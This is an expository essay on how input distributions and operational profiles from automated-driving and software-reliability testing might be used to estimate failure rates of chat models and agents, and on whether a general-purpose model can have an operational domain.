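# Defining an Operational Input Distribution for General-Purpose Language Models

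## How driving tests and software reliability use an input distribution

A general-purpose language model is a program that answers or continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and people use it for whatever they like, such as translating a letter, asking about a rash or fixing a spreadsheet formula. The text a person sends is a prompt. In a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, alternating prompts and replies make up a conversation. An agent is a language model that can also use tools to search the web, run programs or edit files, often over dozens of steps, before it reports back.

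Developers test language models before release, usually on a collection of questions or tasks, and get a result such as "failed on 3% of the items". Users and regulators want to know how often the model will fail once people use it. Estimating that from the test result requires knowing what people will send and how often they will send it. Engineers of safety-critical software, and more recently makers of automated vehicles, have developed ways to get this information for their own systems. Doing the same for a chat assistant or an agent may not be possible, because these methods rest on assumptions that are easier to defend for motorway driving than for conversations with a chat assistant.

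### The domain and the distribution

The industry standard SAE J3016 defines an operational design domain, or ODD, as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function" (quoted in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021). These conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. For example, one car's domain might be motorways in daylight without rain. The idea also applies to other kinds of system, and the general term is operational domain.

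Manufacturers define operational domains loosely. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum read the public descriptions of ten commercial driving systems. GMC's Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Beta) exclude "rain", while comma.ai's openpilot and most other Tesla components exclude "heavy rain". Readers have to guess where rain becomes heavy rain. Taken literally, openpilot's description even allows a picture of a hiking trail, because it excludes things like intersections and sharp curves but not hiking trails. Zhang and colleagues knew of no method for defining an operational domain completely.

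A domain specifies which situations a system has to handle, and a distribution adds how often each one occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the difference with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers each check it on 1,000 photographs. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both testers covered the domain, stayed within it and counted correctly. Germany has about three dogs to every four cats, so the classifier would score 90.7% on random German photographs of the two animals. Either tester could have calculated that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs in that ratio.

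A similar correction changes a published figure about operational domains. Hildebrandt and colleagues checked whether comma.ai's own driving recordings lie inside openpilot's domain, and judged that 46.4% of the images they sampled from an older dataset, and 42.4% from a newer one, did not. However, half of each sample consisted of images on which three versions of openpilot disagreed sharply about the steering angle, and the other half of images on which all three agreed. The images with sharp disagreement make up only 2% of the recordings, against 13% for those with agreement, and they fall outside the domain far more often (69.2% against 23.6% in the older dataset). Weighting the two halves 2 to 13 lowers 46.4% to about 30%, and 42.4% to about 20%. These estimates assume that the 2% and 13%, which Hildebrandt and colleagues give for three datasets together, hold for each one. They also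 leave out the remaining 85% of the images, which nobody sampled.

### From recorded traffic to test cases

Driving researchers get their distribution by recording traffic. They first describe a type of scenario in words. A standard example is the cut-in, in which a car from the next lane moves into the space ahead of the car under test. Zhang and colleagues, following earlier work, call this description a functional scenario. It becomes a logical scenario once a tester names the parameters that matter and gives each a range, such as a gap of 5 to 100 metres. Once every parameter has a single value, it becomes a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run. A tester may also attach probabilities to the ranges, which are called the scenario parameter distribution. These probabilities are needed to estimate a failure probability, but not to search for dangerous cases.

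*Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) gives a full account of how to estimate an input distribution. Twenty people drove a prescribed route, mostly on motorways, in a car with three radars and a camera. The researchers searched the 63 hours of recordings for moments when another vehicle changed lane and became the one directly ahead, and found 289 of these cut-ins. They described each by the other vehicle's speed and sideways position at 50 instants, how long the manoeuvre lasted, how fast the test car was going at the start, and how far ahead the other vehicle was.

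That makes 103 numbers per cut-in, far too many for estimating a joint distribution from a few hundred examples. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, replaces the 103 numbers with a few combinations of them, ordered by how much of the variation between cut-ins each accounts for. The researchers kept the first three, which together account for 84.5% of the variation.

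Then they fitted a probability density, a function that is high where values are common and low where they are rare. Their method was kernel density estimation, which centres a small bell curve on every recorded cut-in and averages the curves:

f(x) = (1/N) · [K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − x_N)]

Here N is the number of recorded cut-ins, x₁ to x_N are their values, and K is the bell curve. The width of the curve matters more than its exact shape. A very narrow curve concentrates the density on the recorded cases, and a very wide one spreads probability over situations that hardly ever happen. The researchers left out one recorded cut-in at a time and chose the width that best predicted the omitted cut-ins from the rest.

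To draw a new test case, De Gelder and colleagues pick a recorded cut-in at random, add a random offset from the bell curve, and convert the three numbers back into speeds and positions. This produces a new cut-in that resembles the recorded ones. They made 10,000 this way from 231 recorded cut-ins and kept the other 58 for checking.

De Gelder, Cator and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios*, give two reasons not to simply replay the recordings. The recordings will not contain every variation, so they may lack the ones on which a given system fails. Most recorded situations are also harmless, so replay spends most of the testing effort on situations that any car can handle. The density also lets a tester fix one value, for instance by having the test car already at its maximum permitted speed, and draw the other values to match.

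The 2022 paper supports this by scoring a set of generated scenarios on its distance from recordings not used in the fitting, with a penalty if the set lies closer to the recordings that were used. Lower scores are better. The same drives had yielded 1,150 scenarios in which the car ahead slows down, and for these the fitted density scored 0.843, against 0.967 for replay. For cut-ins, with a quarter as many examples, the method did hardly better than a plain Gaussian distribution (1.30 against 1.33), which de Gelder and colleagues attribute partly to the smaller dataset.

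What remains is to run the system on the drawn cases, usually in simulation, and count crashes. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, write the quantity they are after as an average. Let R(x) be 1 if the simulated run with parameter values x ends in a crash and 0 if it does not, and let p(x) be the density. Then

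collision probability per cut-in = ∫ R(x) p(x) dx

and the share of crashes among many random draws from p estimates it. Crashes are rare enough that testers often turn to importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and corrects for this with weights.

### The operational profile and the failure probability

Software engineers use a similar construction, and their terms carry over more easily to systems that do not drive. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes from a 1993 article by J. D. Musa the notion of an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions a system meets in use. A demand is one unit of use that can succeed or fail. For the protection software of an industrial plant, it is an occasion on which the plant needs the software to act. In driving, each cut-in can count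 as a demand, and the operational profile then includes both the scenario parameter distribution and how often each type of scenario occurs. The 63 hours of recording above contained between four and five cut-ins and about eighteen cars braking ahead per hour.

According to Zhao, probability applies even to a fixed deterministic program, which fails on the same inputs every time, because the assessor is uncertain. Nobody knows every input on which the program fails or which inputs will come next.

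The failure probability is the chance that the next demand from the operational profile ends in a defined failure. For a deterministic program, Zhao writes it as a sum over all possible demands, in which the probability of a demand counts if the program fails on it and drops out if the program succeeds. Real systems have too many possible demands to list, so testers sort them into task groups, subsets that they treat as alike, and add up over the groups:

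failure probability = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + w_k·p_k

where w is a group's share of all use and p is its failure rate. The sum is exact for any grouping, provided each p is the rate on that group's demands in the mix in which they really occur. This condition is easier to meet if all demands in a group fail about equally often. Wiesbrock therefore advises modellers to keep splitting groups until they do, and concedes that with realistic resources hardly anyone can do so systematically.

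An example with invented numbers shows how much the shares matter. Sort cut-ins by the gap that the other car leaves.

| Gap | Share of cut-ins | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1% | 5% | 0.050% |
| Medium | 19% | 0.1% | 0.019% |
| Long | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The failure probability is 0.069%, or about one failure in 1,450 cut-ins. A test suite with equal numbers of short, medium and long gaps would give (5 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 1.7%, about 25 times higher. That figure is correct for the suite but wrong as an estimate of the failure rate on the road.

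Such a suite can also rank two cars in the wrong order. For example, a second car that fails on 1% of short gaps and 1% of medium gaps would fail 0.67% of the suite, much less than the first car's 1.7%. But in traffic its failure probability is 0.01% + 0.19% = 0.20%, nearly three times the first car's, because medium gaps are nineteen times as common as short ones.

In the formula, the failure rates come from the system and the shares come from its user. If the first car drove on a crowded ring road, where 5% of cut-ins are short and 19% medium, its failure probability would rise from 0.069% to 0.269% with no change to the car. This dependence on use is the core of Zhao's argument that a model's reliability can be stated only for a specified use. One person can often send a program inputs that trigger a fault, while another using the same program almost never does. Zhao gives the example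 of GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. On a plain weighted average, someone whose work resembles the first set four times out of five would see about 84% correct answers, and someone with the opposite mix about 62%. These mixes are hypothetical, as were the ones in the research Zhao cites, and nobody had measured how real users divide between the two kinds of question.

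Users can also differ in what they count as a failure, so a reliability claim has to specify which person, rule or model decides whether an output is a failure. Zhao sketches a complete claim for a customer-support assistant. One demand is a whole conversation about a billing dispute. A failure is an outcome at or above a stated severity, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private account details. The operator accepts the assistant only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is below 2.5%. If tests gave an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, the operator would have to reject the assistant, even though the estimate itself is below 2.5%. The numbers are made up, and Zhao presents the scheme as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated as a whole.

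The simplest way to test such a claim is to draw demands at random from the profile and measure the share that fail. Textbook statistics then give the margin of error, provided that the draws are independent, the system stays the same throughout, the grader makes no mistakes, and the profile matches real use. A wrong profile biases the estimate, and a larger sample does not correct this. If test conversations share a user or an incident, 2,000 of them can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones, so the calculated margin of error is too narrow. A new version of the system can invalidate the old result.

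### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate reliability

The equal-thirds suite gives a bad estimate but is good for finding failures. The first car would fail about twice in 3,000 cut-ins drawn from the operational profile, about 30 of which would have short gaps. It would fail about 51 times in 3,000 cut-ins split into equal thirds, which would give an engineer far more information for repairing it.

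Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing by purpose. Debug testing deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases to find informative failures, so that developers can fix their causes. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and checks whether the evidence supports a claim about the remaining failures. Zhao compares them to driving lessons and the driving examination. An instructor makes the pupil repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner wants to see something like ordinary driving. Zhao admits the comparison is loose, since no examiner picks routes to match the statistics of everyday traffic. Choosing test inputs to provoke failures is a failure search, usually called red-teaming for language models.

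A 1984 study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM software products is the standard evidence that the number of faults is a poor measure of reliability. As Zhao reports it, about a third of the faults Adams counted each surfaced, on average, about once in 5,000 years. Faults that rare can still turn up in a vendor's records, because 5,000 installations accumulate 5,000 years of use every year, but removing them does next to nothing for any one customer. In Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, fixing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

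Conversely, a long list of failures from a failure search proves that those failures are possible. Whether users will meet them once a day or once in 5,000 years depends on how common each kind of use is, which the search did not measure. Zhao considers most public benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models, closer to debug testing because their curators chose hard tasks to expose weaknesses. A benchmark can still support a reliability claim if somebody can show how its tasks relate to a particular population's use.

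One set of tests can serve both purposes. If the tester in the cut-in example records results separately for short, medium and long gaps, multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of traffic, and adds the results, the suite that reported 1.7% gives 0.069%. The tester must know the shares and have tested every group that occurs in traffic, because weighting can't supply a failure rate for an untested group.

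Zhao makes an exception for attackers. An attacker chooses inputs in response to a system's defences, so the risk might not follow any profile of ordinary use, and a low average failure probability does not show that the system is secure.

### What a driving distribution leaves uncertain

The cut-in table assumed that 1% of cut-ins have short gaps. If the true share is 2%, and the share of long gaps is one percentage point lower, the failure probability rises from 0.069% to 0.119%. Short gaps are the rarest group and have the fewest recorded examples, but they account for nearly three quarters of the original failure probability. This is usually the case in driving tests, because a good system crashes only in extreme cases.

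A 2025 paper by de Gelder and colleagues shows how much the choice of density model can change an estimated collision probability. They took 2,916 cut-ins from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and described each by four values: the speed of the car under test, the forward and sideways speeds of the other car, and the distance between them. They fitted both a kernel density estimate and a normalizing flow to these data. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns to transform a simple bell curve into the shape of the data. They then simulated the same driver model, a set of braking rules used as a benchmark for automated cars, on cut-ins from each density. The collision probability was roughly 40 times higher on average with the kernel estimate than with the normalizing flow.

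The recordings are not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth. The researchers scored both densities on cut-ins that they had kept out of the fitting. The flow usually did better across all of these cut-ins. On the most extreme ones, where the crashes happen, the kernel estimate did better when fitted with 40% of the data or less, and the two were about level with more data. De Gelder and colleagues suspect that the kernel estimate puts too much probability at the edges. This is plausible, since the method spreads every recorded point outwards, but they say they cannot call either approach better without a ground truth.

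The estimated collision probability kept falling as the researchers used more of the data, so 2,916 cut-ins may be too few for either figure to have settled. When they repeated the kernel calculation 50 times on the full dataset, they got almost the same number every time because the fitting step involves no randomness. That agreement could be mistaken for precision. The study covers a single type of scenario and one simple driver model, and it counts all collisions as equally bad, so the factor of 40 may not apply to other cases. It does show that an estimate can be stable and still depend heavily on a modelling choice that can't be tested with the data.

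More recording would help to some extent. The 2022 paper warns that if the recordings contain no emergency braking and no reckless cut-in, the density is unlikely to produce either, and importance sampling does not solve this. It also notes that the field has not agreed on how much data is enough. Proving safety by distance driven, without a distribution, would require impractical distances. Recordings are also specific to where they were made. Twenty people driving one prescribed route, mostly motorway, yield a distribution for that route, and using it for city streets or another country would require assuming that it still holds there.

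The choice of parameters also matters. De Gelder and colleagues described a cut-in by five hand-picked values, assuming that the other car kept a constant speed and moved sideways along a smooth curve. This scored clearly worse on their distance measure than using combinations derived from the data (1.70 against 1.30, where lower is better). Such simplifications are still common, and the four-value description in the 2025 comparison also assumes that the other car keeps its speed.

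Finally, other drivers react to the car under test. In the simulated cut-ins, the other car follows a fixed path whatever the tested car does. On a real road, an automated car that leaves long gaps may well experience more cut-ins than the human drivers in the recordings did, and its traffic would then differ from the recorded traffic. De Gelder and colleagues propose replacing the fixed path with a model of driver behaviour, whose settings become further parameters in the distribution. Somebody would then have to show that real drivers behave like the model when the car in front of them is automated.

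## What counts as one input to a chat model or an agent

A cut-in starts when a car begins to change lanes and ends a few seconds later, so two researchers searching the same recording should mostly agree on how many there are. A chat log is harder to divide, because someone could count messages, conversations, problems customers wanted solved, or hours the service ran. Each way of counting gives a different failure probability for the same log and needs its own assumptions about which results are independent.

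### From a single prompt to a period of service

The smallest unit that could count as one input is a single prompt with its reply. Zhao thinks this can suit a narrow service that works like a classifier, such as one that sorts incoming emails. Most benchmarks also use this unit.

In a longer chat, each reply depends on the earlier messages. A prefix is a logged conversation up to and including a user's message, so it preserves that history. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) have a new OpenAI model write one reply to each prefix, and a grader judges only that reply. They sample user messages uniformly, so a conversation with ten user messages has ten chances to supply a prefix. This gives people who hold long conversations more weight than they would have if whole conversations were sampled.

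A whole conversation is closer to what a customer cares about, but someone has to decide where it begins and ends. In Zhao's customer-support example, it begins with a new billing dispute and ends when the assistant answers adequately or hands over to a human, the customer gives up, or the exchange reaches a turn limit. The specification must define which of these endings are failures and what the assistant forgets before the next conversation.

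For an agent, the unit can be the entire task, from the instruction to the final report. Grading only the report could miss errors such as charging a customer twice while rebooking a flight correctly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore had a language model check the full record of each run on simulated airline customer-service tasks. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Zhao adds that an agent's operational profile has to cover the state of its environment, its tools and permissions, and the points at which a human intervenes.

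A period of service is a suitable unit for a system that runs continuously, such as an agent that monitors a server. The result is then a rate of incidents per hour. Converting between this rate and a failure probability requires knowing the traffic. An assistant that fails in 5% of conversations causes two incidents an hour at 40 conversations an hour and four at 80, even though the assistant is the same.

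| One demand | One failure | Results are plausibly independent if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The reply is wrong | Each prompt is a separate random draw and opens a fresh session |
| Prefix | The next reply is bad, given the logged history | The prefixes come from different conversations and users |
| Conversation | It ends badly, or does harm on the way | The conversations share no customer, incident or stored memory |
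| Agent task | The result is wrong, or any step breaks a rule | The tester restores files, accounts and databases before each task |
| Period of service | An incident of a stated kind occurs | No outage or faulty update spans several periods |

### One set of billing disputes, counted twice

Suppose a company logs 1,000 billing-dispute conversations. The assistant replies twice in 800 of them and twelve times in the other 200, for a total of 4,000 replies. Eighty replies contain materially wrong advice, each in a different conversation. In 50 of these conversations the customer notices and the assistant corrects itself, and in the other 30 the customer leaves with the wrong advice. Another 25 conversations reach the turn limit without an answer or a handover, although every reply in them is accurate.

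| What the company counts | Failures | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with wrong advice | 80 | 4,000 | 2.0% |
| Conversations with any wrong advice | 80 | 1,000 | 8.0% |
| Conversations that end in failure | 55 | 1,000 | 5.5% |

The rate per reply appears to be within the 2.5% limit that Zhao's hypothetical operator sets for conversations, but the rate per conversation is more than twice that limit.

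No general formula converts one rate into the other. If every reply failed independently 2% of the time, a conversation with two replies would contain a wrong one with probability 1 − 0.98² = 4.0%, and a conversation with twelve with probability 1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5%. Over the whole log, about 7.5% of conversations would contain a wrong reply, close to the 8% in the table. If instead the assistant misread 16 accounts and repeated each mistake five times, the rate per reply would still be 2%, but only 1.6% of conversations would contain wrong advice. Counting per reply also gives more weight to long conversations, which make up 20% of the conversations here but 60% of the replies.

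### Inputs that depend on the model

A customer's second message responds to the assistant's first reply. If u₁ and u₂ are the user's messages and a₁ and a₂ the replies, the probability of a conversation with two replies is

P(u₁) · M(a₁ | u₁) · P(u₂ | u₁, a₁) · M(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂)

where P describes the users and M the model. The formula shows why a new model changes the inputs. Even if users go on reacting by exactly the same rules, a different M produces different first replies, and so a different mix of second messages. A log from one model is therefore only an approximation of what the next one will receive.

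*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding session in which 70% of requests are to write code and 30% are to debug it. Suppose that every debugging request follows a faulty piece of code, and that a new model writes half as many faulty pieces. For every 700 requests to write code, there would be 150 debugging requests instead of 300, so debugging would fall from 30% of requests to about 18%. A developer who tested the new model on the old log would still give it 30% debugging requests, and the code to be debugged would be the old model's. Over time, the first message can change too, because people who find an assistant good at something will probably ask it for more of that. The paper mentions this feedback between users and model but leaves it out of its calculations.

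An agent's input depends on its own earlier output even more directly, because a tool returns whatever the agent's command produced. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation. A tester can draw the task and the starting state of the files from a distribution in advance, but the later tool results must come from a real or simulated environment that responds to the agent.

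Williams and colleagues measured how much a change of model matters in ordinary chat. They had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own traffic and from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, using the same set-up. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5, much less than the largest errors from other sources in their forecasts. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve the estimates. These results suggest that a log from a recent, similar model can be good enough for rough estimates. However, the two models are closely related, and the data excluded coding agents and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence about a model with substantially new abilities to act. Users and topics may also have changed between the two periods, and the effects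 of those changes could have partly cancelled out the effect of the model.

The same dependence exists in driving, but probably to a smaller degree. Zhao lists driver behaviour as part of a vehicle's operational profile, along with routes, weather and traffic. An automated car does not affect the weather or the road, and another driver usually has a reason to change lanes before encountering the car. A cut-in also lasts only seconds. Recorded cut-ins are therefore a reasonable starting point for testing a different car, even though drivers may react to the gaps it leaves. In a chat, however, everything after the first message may depend on what the model wrote.

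### One demand in many wordings

Even a single prompt hides a choice. Two customers who ask why their bill went up may use different words, languages or attachments, and a tester has to decide whether they have made the same demand. Zhao handles this with a profile on two levels. The upper level, P(d), is how often a given population of users makes the demand d. The lower level, K(x | d), is how often they express that demand as the exact input x. If F(x) is the chance that the system fails on x, then

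failure probability = Σ over d of P(d) · [Σ over x of K(x | d) · F(x)]

Zhao compares this to a calculator that ignores spaces, so that "17+25" and "17 + 25" always give the same answer. For such a program, F(x) is the same for every x within a demand, so the lower level makes no difference. For a language model, F(x) may differ within a demand. A tester who samples real messages at random has already included the variation in wording, so adding it again would count it twice.

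The best-known evidence is a 2024 paper by Sclar and colleagues. According to Zhao, it found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning when the prompts included a few solved examples. The most comparable recent figures are smaller. In *PROOF* (2026), a test of factual knowledge on 18 model deployments, neutral rewording lowered one model's accuracy by as much as 26.5 points and raised another's by up to 14.8. Both extremes came from the same instruction to be concise, and *PROOF* reports them descriptively, without testing each for significance.

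*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on about 20 rewordings of each problem and found an average gap of 74.7 points between worst-case and best-case accuracy. This gap is close to Sclar's 76 points but measures something different. In the worst case, a problem counts as solved only if the model solves the original and every rewording. In the best case, one success is enough. Phi-4, for example, scored 93.4% on the original wording of a set of school mathematics problems, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best. The gap grows with the number of rewordings. A model that solved each version independently 97% of the time would solve all 20 versions only 54% of the time. Some rewordings are also probably unlike anything a user would type, such as an arithmetic problem told as a scene in an artist's studio, or one expanded into a string of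 questions.

A failure probability depends on the average over the wordings people use, and averages often change much less than individual answers do. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing changed the accuracy of six models by less than three points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable change in how often four models put a living subject first across 262 rewritten prompts, but its instructions kept the rewrites very close to the originals.

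A model's average score can stay stable even when many of its individual answers change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks, with at least five equivalent wordings per question. Human annotators agreed with the study's automatic equivalence check on 97–98% of the pairs they examined. The median model answered 55% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others. That share was 20–24% on two mathematics benchmarks and one tool-use benchmark. It was 6% on SimpleQA, where models got most questions wrong in every wording.

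Random variation in the output doesn't explain all of this. When Qwen-3 8B answered the same wording of a TruthfulQA question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% when the two wordings differed. Faghih and colleagues found more disagreement between different wordings than between repeated samples in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark they compared.

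The variation matters for a profile because some users, such as people writing in a second language, may favour wordings on which a model does worse than average. Faghih and colleagues give each wording equal weight because nobody knows the real frequencies, so their averages describe users only to the extent that those frequencies are roughly equal. Zhao suggests learning the frequencies from how users edit and rephrase their own requests. If that fails, an assessor could calculate the failure rate under each of several plausible distributions and report the highest.

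Rewording also ties the choice of wording to the choice of demand, because someone who gets a bad answer may rephrase the question and try again. Faghih and colleagues looked at 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average success. For 53% of the pairs, which model was better depended on whether it had to succeed on only one of five wordings or on all five. One success may be enough in a conversation where the user can recognise a wrong answer, but a company that runs the same kind of request unattended for thousands of customers needs the model to succeed every time.

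For agents, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task with five paraphrased instructions on 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Many of the models remained sensitive to phrasing, and the latest ones generally improved modestly. The study's score is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original instructions, capped at 1. It therefore doesn't reflect improvements in accuracy from paraphrasing, and it stays at 1 if some tasks start to fail while as many others start to succeed.

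### Shared conversations, customers and memories

If the assistant misreads an account in its second reply, its third and fourth are likely to be wrong as well. These replies are separate rows in a log, but they add little new evidence about how often the assistant misreads accounts. The usual correction for equal-sized groups is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of replies, m the number per conversation, and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two replies in the same conversation. With 200 conversations of ten replies each and ρ = 0.5, the 2,000 replies are worth about 364 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 2.3 times as wide as a naive calculation gives. Miller, in a 2024 paper summarised by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language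 Models*, recommends standard errors that account for such clusters.

In their 2026 paper on memory, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues try to measure dependence within a session. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a long series of benchmark tasks without clearing the conversation, using separate sessions for reading questions and programming. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a session is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own success rate. For Claude's reading questions they chose three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and the session had a 94–98% chance of staying in the same state from one task to the next. Their estimates were much less certain than those from a method that treated the tasks as independent, and they conclude that assuming independence can lead to overconfidence.

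But their data give only weak support for real dependence. The model with three states predicted Claude's later reading results barely better than a model with one state (log scores of −72.215 and −72.427), and a single state predicted best in two of the four sessions. Shuffling the results should have removed any dependence on their order, but it made the uncertainty interval slightly wider. On simulated independent data, the hidden Markov model gave an interval more than five times as wide as the simpler method did. Much of the extra uncertainty may therefore come from the model they fitted. They describe the work as a proof of concept and say that sessions built from benchmarks are no substitute for real conversations.

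Some assistants also keep notes about a user and consult them in later sessions, so a new conversation can depend on earlier ones. The 2025 paper by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assumes independence only for sessions that retain nothing from earlier ones. It notes that for software with memory, an "input" may have to mean everything the system has received since its last reset. For an assistant with lasting memory, that could be a user's entire history with it.

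In the billing example, suppose the assistant stores the wrong tariff for a customer in March. Disputes in April and May begin with the same error, so three failed conversations have one cause. The company would do better to sample customers and follow each one over time than to sample conversations. It would also have to decide what to do with the stored notes when it changes models, since the new model would start from the old one's notes. A test with empty memories estimates the failure rate only for new customers.

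## Whether a general-purpose model can have an operational domain

The billing assistant in the earlier examples has a rough boundary because it has an obvious job, which is to talk with one company's customers about their bills. The language model it runs on has no such job, and may draft a wedding speech for one person and repair a payroll program for another. Several researchers have concluded that nobody can define an operational domain for such a model, or build a test that represents its use.

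### The argument from the missing purpose

Put together from its various versions, the argument runs as follows.

1. An operational domain states the conditions in which a system is meant to work, so somebody must have meant the system for some use.
2. The developer of a general-purpose model has no particular use in mind.
3. A general-purpose model therefore has no operational domain.
4. Test items can represent a system's use only if testers know what belongs to that use. Without a domain they don't know, so no test set represents the use of a general-purpose model.

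The claim about test sets comes mainly from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), which criticises the habit of treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards general ability. The objection is about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Every test set is a finite collection of items gathered in a particular setting, so a high score can't establish general ability. The paper compares such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through several rooms of oddly sorted exhibits, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

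*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) applies the objection to agents in companies. A benchmark may reward test-taking skill without measuring how well an agent uses tools over many steps, makes decisions under uncertainty and completes real tasks.

Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, written for Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute with its own procedure for assessing AI applications. They consider it "practically impossible" to construct a counterpart of the driving domain for a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. They argue that testers can show trustworthiness only for a specific application, for three reasons. First, evidence about an open-ended number of tasks is always incomplete. Second, desirable properties compete,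 for instance when a more accurate model is also less fair, and testers can't decide which to favour until they know the application. Third, the same function can carry very different risks. Recognising people in camera images carries little risk when it is used to switch on a porch light, but a great deal when it is used to run a train without a driver.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers can work out the hazards of a specific function from what it does and where it operates. For a generic system, they would have to consider every function anyone might ask of it, in every environment.

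Open-endedness can't be the whole difficulty, because a motorway also produces an endless variety of situations. But in driving, a few numbers can describe another car cutting in, and a car that copes with a gap of 40 metres will usually cope with one of 41. No such scale connects reviewing a contract with writing a poem, so a good result on one of these tasks is much weaker evidence about the other.

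There is also a gap between the third and fourth steps. A domain depends on what somebody intended, but an operational profile describes what users actually do. In any given month, the users of a chat service send a definite mix of messages, whatever the developer intended. A random sample of those messages would represent that month's use. A missing purpose therefore doesn't rule out a distribution, but it makes it harder to say which outputs are failures. Mock and colleagues give the example of somebody who types a cake recipe into an assistant for troubleshooting internet connections. Whether the assistant should help, decline or redirect the person depends on its purpose.

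### One domain for each application

Khlaaf (2023) accepts much of this argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits. The report says that evaluating general-purpose models has become "intractable" because they have so many applications and no defined operational envelope. But Khlaaf denies that anyone has to evaluate a model for all conceivable tasks first. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard procedure for a generic vehicle. Likewise, a company that wants to use a general-purpose model in several fields should do one risk assessment for each intended use. On this view, even if the second step of the argument is true, it does little to rule out an operational domain, because the domain belongs to the application.

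Khlaaf proposes five categories for describing such a domain. The right-hand column below applies them to the billing assistant.

| Category | Examples in Khlaaf's list | For the billing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 17 fields, including finance, health, law and education | Billing disputes at one company |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the system uses, data labellers, human overseers | Customers, and staff who take over difficult cases |
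| Vector, the route by which a hazard arises or spreads | Training data, the model, software, interfaces, maintenance | The chat window and the stored policy documents |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, religion | Customers who write in a second language |
| Assets | Data, money, computing power, staff | Account records |

An assessor starts from one application, goes through the combinations of the other categories, and records each hazard with its trigger and likely effects. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresent some groups of patients. The field is health, the person at risk is an end user, the vector is the training data, and the protected characteristic is race. The trigger is a patient whose skin is not white, and the effect is a higher risk that the classifier misses a cancer. The assessor then grades the hazard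 on four levels of severity and five of frequency, proposes changes, and grades it again until no undesirable risk remains.

This procedure organises a search for hazards but doesn't produce a distribution. Khlaaf leaves determining likelihoods outside the paper's scope and calls estimating the failure probabilities of AI systems an open problem. An assessor who grades a hazard as "occasional" therefore needs another basis for that judgement.

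The categories also differ from the conditions in a driving domain. It is possible to check whether a car is driving in "daylight without rain", even if some cases are borderline, but the category "human health" doesn't settle whether an assistant for pharmacists should answer a patient who asks about a rash. Protected characteristics and assets mostly describe who might suffer and what a company might lose. An assessor needs to know this, but it doesn't define where use should stop. Khlaaf illustrates the method with three hazards and encourages organisations to add finer categories, but a company would have to write the boundary itself.

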